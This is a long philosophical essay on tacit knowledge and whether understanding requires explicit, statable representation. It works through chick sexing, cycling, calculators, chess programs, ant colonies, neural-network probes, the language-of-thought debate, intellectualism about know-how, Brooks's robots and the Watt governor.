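# Tacit models in distributed systems: does understanding require a representation that someone can state?

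## Tacit knowledge, explicit symbols and distributed systems

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot put into words. The idea entered philosophy in the mid-twentieth century as a claim about people, especially scientists and craftsmen. Philosophers and computer scientists have since applied it to calculators, insect colonies and neural networks. These systems often behave as though they had a model of their environment, meaning a structure, inside or outside the system, that corresponds to regularities in the environment and guides behaviour because of that correspondence. Yet they may contain no explicit statement of those regularities. It is disputed whether a system without such a statement has a model at all, and whether it understands anything.

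Chick sexing is a stock example of a skill that people cannot put into words. Poultry farmers want to separate male from female chicks as soon as they hatch, but the visible difference is slight. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, gives the usual figures: after four to six weeks of training, a new sexer can sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, and after years of practice can sort 1,000 to 1,400 an hour with 98 per cent accuracy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart implied that even the sexers could not explain how they did it. Thornton thinks that this distorts the case. Sexers often learned with the help of diagrams, which they outgrew, and they had to judge at a glance because handling the chick changed the visual cue. The theory was simple enough to draw, but learning to see the difference in time took weeks.

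### What a person can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, built a theory of knowledge on cases of this kind. He set it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Two of his examples recur in the later literature. People can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. A cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance.

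Someone else can explain how a cyclist balances even if the cyclist cannot. Polanyi (1966) writes in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on the same side, with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. In a steady turn, gravity pulls the leaning rider over and the centrifugal effect pushes him upright. These balance when tan α = v²/(gr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so for small angles r is roughly v²/(gα). At 5 metres per second, a lean of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) requires a curve with a radius of about 25 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 6 metres.

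Polanyi's point was that a learner who memorised the formula would still fall off. The formula is also incomplete. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the centrifugal force becomes too weak at very low speed and is replaced by a related force that depends on how fast the rider turns the handlebar. Even riders who know only the formula manage to balance at low speed.

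Polanyi explained such skills by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone who feels his way in the dark with a stick at first notices the jerks against his palm. With practice he stops attending to them and feels the objects at the far end instead. In Polanyi's terms, he now attends *from* the jerks *to* the objects, with subsidiary awareness of the jerks and focal awareness of the objects. Turning attention back to the details can wreck the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and seizes up. Subsidiary awareness need not be unconscious. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, cites a skier who is intensely aware of controlling his whole body but could not name the principles by which he stays upright.

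There is something odd about claiming to know a thing that one cannot tell, since the claimant seems to need to say what the thing is. Polanyi (1964), in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, answered with an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. Soon the subjects showed signs of expecting the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when questioned they could not identify those syllables. The experimenter could. The oddity disappears once two people share the roles, and the case shows that "statable" is incomplete until one adds by whom. (Charles Eriksen, another psychologist, disputed the finding in 1956. By Polanyi's account he had come round to it by 1960.)

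So far the claim is modest, and Polanyi granted that motion studies may later identify some of the muscular acts that a performer could not describe. But he also made the much stronger claim that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because even a written rule is useless until someone understands how to apply it. Someone who has memorised a driving manual must still learn at the wheel what its sentences refer to. To extend this claim to recognition in general, Polanyi has to hold that every act of recognising something rests on clues the person is not attending to. Thornton denies this. Recognising a colour need not rest on noticing anything else, and a man may recognise his own raincoat by attending to the way the sleeve meets the shoulder, a detail he can point to but lacks the tailor's vocabulary to describe. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the examples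 of the bicycle and the shock syllables.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), had drawn a different distinction, between knowing *how* to do something and knowing *that* something is the case. A boy may learn chess by watching games and finding out which of his moves the other players allow, without ever hearing a rule. He knows how to play before he knows that bishops move diagonally. Ryle denied that knowing how reduces to knowing that, arguing that the reduction would lead to a regress. His distinction concerns whether a person knows a skill or a fact, whereas Polanyi's concerns whether the person can tell what they know. The two differ because some skills can be told, as when a cook explains a technique well.

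The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by why it goes unsaid. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but do not, because they are keeping a secret or do not realise that the listener lacks it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the make-up of human bodies and brains. For example, there is a formula for balancing a bicycle, but people fall too fast to apply it, though a quick enough machine could. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. Collins's example is riding in traffic, which takes a feel for conventions that vary from place to place. He had already explored this last kind in *Changing Order* (1985), where, as Thornton recounts, he asked how people know whether someone who says "2, 4, 6, 8" wants the next even number or is starting a cheer.

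### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Polanyi's test is whether a person can tell what they know. It doesn't show what is inside the knower, because a brain might contain an internal sentence that its owner cannot report. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), asked about the contents of the system itself. Spitzer (2016) sets out Dennett's three categories in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An *explicit* representation is a distinct item in a system, such as a sentence, a symbol or a data entry, that carries a content and that the system reads and uses. A content is *implicit* if it follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A content is *tacit* if it is built into how the system works and no item expresses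 it.

Dennett illustrated the tacit case with a pocket calculator. When someone keys in 2 + 2 and the display shows 4, the calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results. It does not store "2 + 2 = 4" or any axioms from which that would follow. Engineers arranged the circuits so that their operation conforms to arithmetic. A calculator that looked up each answer in a stored table of sums would represent those sums explicitly but behave the same way, so a user watching the display might never know which kind it was.

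In another of Dennett's examples, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett reported that nothing in the program, at any level, meant "I should get my queen out early".

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) considers how a chess program could have a tendency to bring its queen out too early. It sets aside the case in which a general rule about deploying the highest-rated piece might lead the program to construct the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs, because that goal would be explicit. In a more interesting case, the program considers its low-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to find in an opening, the program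 will turn to the queen far too soon. The order of its operations embodies the mistaken assumption that other moves will not do.

The cause may also lie partly outside the machine. Suppose the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents all exploit this in much the same way, so that only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions that list turns and use a parked car as a landmark. They will take a visitor to the right house even though they don't contain its location, as long as the streets haven't changed and nobody has moved the car.

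Cummins then considers a program that does contain the line "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", as an instruction. He says that the chess system executes this instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches without representing any rule about stretching. A programmer can read the line, and so can the software that runs the program, but the chess system cannot use it as a premise or revise it after losing games. Cummins thinks belief requires both abilities, so he resists saying that the program thinks it should bring out its queen. Dennett accepts that description because it predicts what the program does, though he and Cummins need not disagree about any step the machine takes.

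Whether tacit contents count as representations is also open. Spitzer argues that they do, because a representation is anything that carries information and has the function of carrying it. The calculator's circuits meet both conditions by design, while a rubber band, one might add, does not have that function. Spitzer's conclusion is fairly easy to reach, since it relies on an everyday sense of "information" that Spitzer admits is vague. The argument does not show that the parts of the circuit correspond to anything in arithmetic, which having a model would require.

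### Four questions

Arguments about these cases often conflate four questions: whether the system has a model at all, whether the model is explicit, who can state it, and whether having it amounts to understanding. The answers can vary independently. In Polanyi's example, a person who puts on spectacles that swap left and right can immediately state the complete solution, that whatever appears on the left is on the right, but the statement does not guide his movements and he still blunders about the room. The psychologist George Stratton, who ran the first such experiment in 1896, needed eight days before he could find his way.

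A thermostat is a simple test case. In an old-fashioned one, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The bend controls the heater because it corresponds to the temperature, so it is a very small model, though only of the present temperature. Nothing in the device corresponds to how fast the room warms up. The bend is arguably explicit, since it is a distinct item that stands for the temperature and drives the switch. The rule "if it is too cold, turn on the heating" is tacit, because only the wiring embodies it. The thermostat cannot state either of them, although an engineer can. Few people would say that the thermostat understands heating, but the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett will sometimes treat a thermostat as having beliefs relevant to its goals, because doing so yields correct predictions.

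It is uncertain whether the cyclist has a model at all. His movements fit the physicist's equation, but a nervous system might produce much the same movements without containing anything that corresponds to the equation, just by turning the handlebar toward each fall, faster when the fall was faster. Balance also depends on the bicycle. The Swiss Physical Society reports that some bicycles proved unridable, which showed how much depends on the geometry of the steering. A physicist can state the rule and most riders cannot, but even the physicist does not ride by it. Polanyi counted practical mastery as a form of understanding, but anyone who thinks understanding requires being able to say why the bicycle stays up will deny that the cyclist understands.

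In a colony of termites or ants, it is also hard to say who or what the knower is. The colony is a distributed system, meaning that its behaviour comes from many interacting parts, none of which directs the whole. *Why are there minds* (Tufts Now, 2017) quotes Dennett as saying that a termite mound has "no architect termite". The insects build it by doing what natural selection has fitted them to do. Much of their coordination is *stigmergy*, in which individuals respond to marks or changes that others have left in the environment. For example, an ant that has found food may lay a trail of scent that other ants follow. The trail guides them because it corresponds to the food's location, so it is a modest sort of model, and it is a distinct item that the ants read, outside all of them. But some colonies come to favour the shorter of two routes because ants on it complete their trips sooner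 and mark it more often, and nothing in the colony represents the fact that this route is shorter. A biologist could measure the routes and state that fact, but if anything in the colony understands it, it is probably not a single ant.

### Contents spread over many units

In an artificial neural network, the question of which items carry which contents becomes hard to answer by inspection. A network of this kind consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength, called weights. Training on examples sets the weights. The numbers that the units compute while the network processes one particular input are its *activations*. Suppose that a network has three units with the following activations for three words:

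| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The whole pattern stands for "cat", and no single unit does. Each unit also helps represent other things, since unit 1 is high for dogs as well, and unit 2 for cars. This is a *distributed representation*, which is different from a distributed system and need not be tacit. If later stages of the network read and use the cat pattern, it is an explicit representation in Dennett's sense, however many units it covers. The regularity that cats meow may well be tacit, because the weights can make the cat pattern lead to the output "meow" without any pattern expressing that fact.

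Researchers look for such contents with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover a given piece of information from the activations. In the example, a probe could add the values of units 1 and 2 and subtract that of unit 3. The result is 1.6 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.2 for car, so a threshold of 1 separates cat from the other two. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. In the table, the change from dog to cat raises unit 2 and lowers unit 3 by the same amount, and that direction might serve as a feature for "cat rather than dog".

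The probe's success, however, shows only that a researcher can read the information from the activations, and the network itself may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. Lowering unit 2 by 0.6 and raising unit 3 by 0.6 turns the cat pattern into the dog pattern exactly, so a network that uses the distinction should switch from "meow" to "woof". But if the later stages take their input only from unit 1, which is 0.9 for both animals, the intervention would not change the output, even though the probe would still tell cats from dogs every time.

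## The view that understanding requires explicit, statable content

Many philosophers would deny that a network which merely links "cat" to "meow" understands anything about cats. They think understanding needs explicit content, though they have meant different things by this. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that a thinker must have structured symbols in its head, whether or not it can report them. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), argued that someone who understands why a thing happens must be able to explain it. Stanley and Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), argued that skill is a kind of factual knowledge, but this claim does not demand explicit content, since it requires neither symbols in the head nor an ability to state anything.

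### Structured symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper criticized connectionism, a movement of the 1980s that modelled the mind as a network of simple units. They defended the older hypothesis that people think in a *language of thought*, in which mental representations are structured like sentences. Simple representations combine into complex ones, whose meanings depend on the meanings and arrangement of their parts. Mental processes respond to this structure, so a process that turns "P and Q" into "P" works whatever P and Q are.

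Two small machines from the paper show the difference. One writes "A" whenever "A & B" appears on its tape. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A & B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the expression "A & B" contains "A" as a part, and the machine works by detaching it. In the network only the labels have parts, and an engineer could replace them with any others without changing what the nodes do. Spreading each node over many units would not give it parts of this kind, just as the three numbers in the pattern for "cat" in the earlier table were not words.

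The argument for the language of thought begins with a fact about people that Fodor and Pylyshyn call *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Thoughts would not be related in this way if people acquired them as a tourist memorises lines from a phrase book. The tourist can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that such a general regularity needs an explanation. They also assume, as connectionists do, that having a thought means being in a state that represents something. If the two states about John and the girl consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, a mind that can be in one can also be in the other. If each state is a separate node, nothing in the network's design links the ability to have one thought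 to the ability to have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents the world.

They made the same point about reasoning. A designer could build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday, but nobody's mind works that way. The parts of a thought must also keep their meanings from one thought to the next. We can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

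This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a good enough rival explanation would defeat it. Its first premise is also an empirical claim, and for nonhuman animals it was partly conjecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

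The argument for a language of thought requires less explicitness than many of its critics supposed. In a symbol-processing computer, the symbols on the tape must be explicit, but the rules for transforming them need not be, because an engineer can wire them in. A program that parses English must explicitly represent the structure of each sentence, but its grammar can be entirely tacit. So a speaker who follows grammar but cannot state it is not a counterexample to the language of thought. The thinker does not need to be able to report the symbols either.

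### Smolensky's distributed codes

Paul Smolensky, a computer scientist, developed a rival explanation of systematicity that still uses a neural network. His *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a way to spread structured information over many units. The method represents *fillers*, such as Jack and Jill, and the *roles* they can play, such as subject and object, as separate lists of numbers, or vectors. To put a filler in a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product. It then adds the results for all the filled roles.

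Suppose Jack is (1, 2), Jill is (5, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). The verb contributes the same to both sentences, so we can leave it out.

| Thought | Subject filled | Object filled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack loves Jill | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (5, −5, 1, −1) | (6, −4, 3, 1) |
| Jill loves Jack | (5, 5, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (6, 4, 3, −1) |

The network can recover who does what from the sum alone. To find the subject of the first thought, it takes the sum in pairs and multiplies each pair by the subject role, which gives 6 − 4 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. It then halves these numbers to correct for the size of the role vector and gets (1, 2), which is Jack. The same operation with the object role gives 10 and 2, which halve to (5, 1), or Jill.

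In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini (1996) argues that such a code explains systematicity without a language of thought. A network that has these fillers, roles and operations can represent Jill loving Jack if it can represent Jack loving Jill. In a symbol system, the parts are present whenever the whole is, as the word "Jack" is present in the sentence, but the vector for Jack could appear in (6, −4, 3, 1) only by coincidence.

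Fodor's side answered with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* states. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as implementations. They pointed out that an ordinary computer is also, at the level of its circuits, a network through which excitation spreads, yet nobody denies that it processes symbols.

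Guarini rejects the second horn of this dilemma. He holds that one description of a system implements another only if the higher-level description is also complete and precise about each step the system takes. Machine code implements a Fortran program in this sense, because one could predict every step from the Fortran. The network multiplies and adds vectors, and no step in that process corresponds to detaching a word from a sentence, so Guarini denies that the network implements a symbol system.

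The remaining objection, which Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised in 1990, is that the network does not really explain systematicity. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "a loves b" only if it could represent "b loves a". But he could equally wire one to represent "a loves b" only if it could represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. In a symbol system, they said, systematicity is built in. Guarini replies that it is also built into Smolensky's design, and that "connectionist architecture" is too loose a category to guarantee anything. That reply seems right. The symbolic explanation also relies on an assumption about grammar, that "John" and "the girl" can both stand on either side of the verb. A language of thought that allowed "John" only as a subject would have the same gaps that Fodor and McLaughlin complained of.

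Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about causes is better. They insisted that the parts of a symbol are physically present and that their arrangement makes the system behave as it does. Fodor (1997) argues in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's vectors encode the structure of a sentence without containing its parts, so the structure would have to explain the facts without causing anything. But in the example above, the network's response to the sum depends on who loves whom. The vector as a whole causes the right answer, whether or not any piece of it counts as a symbol for Jack.

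The two camps did not converge. Hadley disputed Fodor and McLaughlin's reasoning, warning that if it were correct, other existing networks would probably do no better than Smolensky's. *On being systematically connectionist*, a paper from the 1990s, reported that no major defender of the symbolic view had conceded the point in print. The dispute settles less than it might seem to about whether thoughts can be tacit. The network reads and uses the vector (6, −4, 3, 1), so the thought that Jack loves Jill is explicit even if Smolensky is right. He and Fodor disagreed about whether the thought's parts must be explicit too.

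### Knowing how as knowing a fact

People often describe a skill in the same form of words they use to describe knowledge of a fact. To know *where* to swim is to know, of some place, that it is a place to swim. Stanley and Williamson treat knowing *how* to swim similarly. On a simple version of their view, the swimmer knows, of some way of moving, that it is a way to swim. Philosophers call this view *intellectualism*, and Ryle meant his regress argument to refute it.

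The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument in several versions, and the first of them runs as follows for a cook making an omelette:

1. In making the omelette, she uses her knowledge of how to make one.
2. If intellectualism is true, she is using her knowledge of some proposition, say that beaten eggs set over a moderate heat.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, she must first consider it.
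4. Considering a proposition is itself an action, so she must use her knowledge of how to do that.
5. By intellectualism again, this is knowledge of a second proposition, which she must first consider, and so on.

She would never break an egg.

Intellectualists usually reject step 3. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, acting on his knowledge that this will open it without putting that proposition to himself in any form. Step 4 is also doubtful, because it holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but someone who trips does not. Considering a proposition can also be unintentional, as when the proposition that the light is red comes to a driver's mind as he brakes.

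Even if one can use a proposition without first considering it, the regress can start again if using it requires knowing how to apply it. Intellectualists answer that applying what one knows may be more like a reflex than an action. They add that if Ryle insists otherwise, his own account faces the same regress, because someone with his kind of know-how would need further know-how to apply it. Brian Weatherson's 2017 version is harder to dismiss because it concerns intelligence rather than intention. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot while reversing acts intelligently even if she never decided to check. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, so does choosing the right maxim for the situation. One reply is that such a performance may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age.

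This reply may stop the regress, but it allows for intelligent behaviour that no further proposition guides. Ryle had made a similar point with a story adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him another proposition, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. He accepts this but still cannot see that the conclusion follows, and more such propositions don't help. Fodor and Pylyshyn also cite Carroll's story when they say that not all of a computer's rules can be explicit. The regress shows that some of what makes a system follow a rule has to be tacit, though it doesn't refute intellectualism.

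A more direct objection is that someone can know the relevant proposition and still lack the skill. A swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim." The pupil believes it but still can't swim. Intellectualists reply that the pupil knows the right proposition in the wrong way. He thinks of the stroke as something he can see, whereas the swimmer thinks of it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics have called this notion obscure, or suspected that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can execute. Someone who represents swimming in this way has instructions she can carry out. This is clearer, though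 Cummins, who denied that a chess system represents the instructions it executes, would presumably not call it knowledge of a proposition.

Intellectualism has better support from cases in which a person has only one of know-how and ability. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* discusses the philosopher David Carr's example of a dancer who performs his own piece, "Improvisation #15", which happens to match, move for move, a semaphore version of Gray's "Elegy". The dancer has never learned semaphore. He is able to perform the poem but does not know how to, and he would be puzzled if someone asked him for it. Waights Hickman, in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, mentions an arthritic piano teacher who still knows how to play pieces that her hands can no longer manage. So know-how is not simply success or the ability to succeed, but it does not follow that what the dancer lacks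 is knowledge of a proposition. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* suggests that he lacks a reliable link between his ability and the occasions that call for it. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, goes further and finds no reason in Stanley and Williamson's paper to take their thesis seriously.

Carr thought that know-how involves conscious directives about what to do, which suggests that an expert should be able to state them. Physicists and chess grandmasters often have great difficulty doing so. Later intellectualists avoid this problem. Waights Hickman, for example, holds that the content of know-how is a proposition which the knower typically cannot state or bring to consciousness, and may even lack the concepts to express. This version also doesn't require a sentence in the head, and it leaves open whether anything inside a swimmer expresses what she knows. Waights Hickman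 argues that the regress counts against a naive picture of how people represent rules, but not against intellectualism. Such an intellectualist could say that a cyclist who rides well but can explain nothing knows a truth about how to ride.

### Understanding as the ability to explain

Hills sets a requirement for understanding that the swimmer and the cyclist do not meet. She distinguishes understanding *why* something is so from merely knowing why. Mars, for example, usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves westward for some weeks. This happens because the Earth, moving faster on an inner orbit, overtakes it, much as a slower car seems to slide backwards when another passes it. A pupil who hears this from a reliable teacher knows why Mars reverses, but if she can only repeat the explanation, she does not yet understand why.

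According to Hills, someone who understands has abilities that give her control over the explanation. She can follow it when another person gives it, and give it in her own words. She can also infer the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, and do both in similar but not identical cases. The pupil who understands why Mars appears to reverse can work out that Jupiter must appear to reverse too, because the Earth also overtakes Jupiter. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees.

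The account explains why testimony often passes on knowledge without understanding. It is also the only one of the three arguments that requires the ability to state what is understood, and the understander herself must have that ability. Her internal processes matter only insofar as they give her the abilities the account requires. A neural network and a tape machine that explained the motions of the planets equally well would count equally as understanding them.

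In *Understanding without Explanation* (2009), Peter Lipton separated understanding from explanation, which Hills joins. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes and a sense of what had to happen, and argued that people can also get these benefits in other ways, such as by watching an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. Someone who turns the handle and follows the line of sight from the Earth to Mars sees that Mars appears to move backward as the Earth passes it. Lipton thought that a person may gain real insight into the cause this way without being able to put it into words.

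Another of his examples is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, tying a light stone to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction shows that the stones' weight cannot affect how fast they fall, but it does not explain what makes them fall alike. This may well be understanding without explanation, but Galileo's reasoning is easy to state. Only cases like the orrery count against the idea that what one understands must be statable.

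A defender of Hills could say that the person at the orrery *can* explain retrograde motion, by turning the handle for a friend and saying "look, now we overtake it". If a demonstration counts as an explanation in one's own words, Lipton's example is no longer a counterexample, but the requirement can then be met by showing rather than stating. Otherwise the example stands. The person could stop the handle at any point and predict which way Mars will seem to move next, and could do the same for Jupiter if it were added to the model, so it would be odd to say that they have no idea why Mars reverses. They can't pass the insight on without the orrery, and perhaps can't check it against what other people say. These are good reasons to value explanations, but they don't show that understanding consists in being able to give them.

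The orrery is also explicit in a sense, because each brass ball stands for a planet and the person reads the positions off the machine. Its maker must have known how to set the gears. So the example shows that a user can understand without being able to state what he understands, but not that someone can understand when no explicit model exists anywhere.

### A system that succeeds and can state nothing

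Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever under whichever picture shows a square larger than a triangle. It will never be able to state what it has learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected that such a rat could also learn the reverse task, with the triangle larger, and would have taken its success as evidence of structured symbols in its head. Hills's conditions imply that the rat does not understand why the lever brings food, because it can neither follow an explanation nor give one. Someone who accepted both arguments would have to say that the rat thinks in explicit symbols but does not understand why anything happens.

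Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably judge an ant colony more harshly. A scent trail explicitly represents where the food is, but it has no parts that the ants could rearrange to represent something else. On their argument, a system with only such representations should have gaps in what it can do, like a tourist who knows only the sentences in a phrase book. An observer could test this prediction from the system's behaviour alone. If a system had no such gaps and appeared to contain no structured symbols, a defender of the language of thought would have to find the symbols in some disguised form or give up the claim that they are needed.

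Hills's account yields no such prediction. A clockmaker who loses his speech after a stroke may still diagnose faults in watches he has never seen, and it would be harsh to say that he stopped understanding watches when he fell ill. Hills can avoid this conclusion by asking what the clockmaker could explain if his speech were restored. This reply doesn't work for a system that has never had a language, because it has no lost ability to restore. Anyone who makes explanation a condition of understanding has to say that such a system has at most a skill, however reliably it succeeds and however well it handles new cases.

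## The view that skilled behaviour needs no model

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards his song. The philosopher Andy Clark, as Spitzer reports, used Barbara Webb's research on crickets to argue that a single mechanism does what seem to be three tasks: recognising the song of her own species, locating its source and planning a route there. A tube inside the cricket's body is tuned to the frequency of her species' song, and she turns towards the side on which she hears the song more strongly. The male repeats his song in short bursts, and each burst sets off another turn and a few more steps, so she corrects her course as she goes. Clark concluded that she does this without anything "really worth calling internal representations".

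Philosophers and roboticists who generalise from such cases deny that thinking depends on inner states that represent the world, an assumption that Fodor and the connectionists shared. They hold that a body in constant contact with its surroundings can respond to them directly, and that a model would often only add something to keep up to date.

### Robots without a central plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued for this view by building robots. Earlier mobile robots built a description of the room from sensor data, and a central processor reasoned about that description and the robot's goals before the robot moved. These robots worked in tidy, specially prepared rooms but performed badly elsewhere. "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) describes robots that Brooks built in layers, each of which connected sensing to movement by itself. In one robot, the lowest layer steered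 away from nearby obstacles, a second chose a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third picked out distant places and steered toward them. The layers all ran at once, and a higher one could override a lower one, but none kept a description of the room for the others to use.

Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started to reach once they had stopped turning, so the part that steered the wheels did not need to send it a message when Herbert had lined itself up with a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Brooks advised researchers to "use the world as its own model".

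*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a later survey with nearly the same title, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him as rejecting all representation. He had rejected the traditional schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed representations that were partial models of the world. Herbert's wheel signal might count as a very small partial model, since it corresponds to whether the robot is moving and the arm depends on that correspondence.

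### Skilled coping

Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar conclusion by thinking about human experts. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds an instructor has given her. After some years she changes gear when the situation calls for it, and may be unable to recall the speeds. Dreyfus called this kind of activity *skilled coping*. He borrowed an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in which a gallery visitor moves back and forth in front of a painting until the view feels right. She feels that she is too close or too far away and moves to reduce the discomfort, without first working out the best distance.

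Dreyfus also thought that common sense depends on skills of this kind. Someone looking for a present to take to a dinner party may consider flowers, but does not consider and reject twenty cans of tuna. He doubted that any list of facts about presents could reproduce this skill, because the list would need further facts about when each entry mattered.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tried to show that experts can do without deliberate reasoning. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they describe asking Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that he was not consciously working through the consequences of each move, but much weaker evidence about what was happening in his brain, since a chess computer searches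 through millions of explicit positions without conscious deliberation. Hubert Dreyfus accepted that practice changes the brain, and he later pointed to neural networks as a model of how. A trained network can respond to a new situation in a way that suited similar past ones, without storing a record of any of them.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the view a precise example in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995). A steam engine in a factory has to turn at a constant speed, although the heat of the fire varies and workers keep connecting and disconnecting machinery. One could imagine a computational governor that solved the problem in steps:

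1. Measure the speed of the engine.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how much to change it.
4. Calculate the valve adjustment that will produce this change.
5. Adjust the valve and start again.

Each step passes a number to the next, and the numbers represent speeds, pressures and valve positions.

James Watt solved the problem in the eighteenth century without any of this. His engine turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens.

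Van Gelder described the arms with this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between each arm and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the arm's length and r is a friction constant. The left-hand side is the angle's acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the rotation, which grows with the square of the spindle's speed. The second is the pull of gravity, which brings the arm down. The third is friction at the hinges, which opposes the arm's movement. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging past the angle where they should settle.

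The arms settle when the first two terms are equal, which for a raised arm means that cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). If the arms are 20 centimetres long and the spindle turns at 8 radians per second (about 76 revolutions a minute), they settle at about 40 degrees. At 10 radians per second, they settle at about 61 degrees.

This equation treats the engine's speed as fixed, as though the arms were disconnected from the valve. In a working engine, a second equation describes how the speed changes with the valve setting, which depends on the angle of the arms. The angle and the speed each continuously affect how the other changes, so no moment in this process corresponds to "measure" or "compare".

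Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, even though the two are correlated. He argued that many things correlate without one representing the other, and that the equations explain the governor completely without the concept of representation. The correlation is also imperfect. If the spindle jumps from 8 to 10 radians per second, the arms are for a moment still at 40 degrees, the angle for the old speed. He also thought that "standing for" was too simple a relation to describe two quantities that continuously affect each other.

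William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms does represent the speed. He argued that the valve cannot respond directly to the speed of the flywheel, so the engine needs something that varies with the speed and can move the valve. Watt put the arms there to carry information about the speed in a form that the valve's linkage can use.

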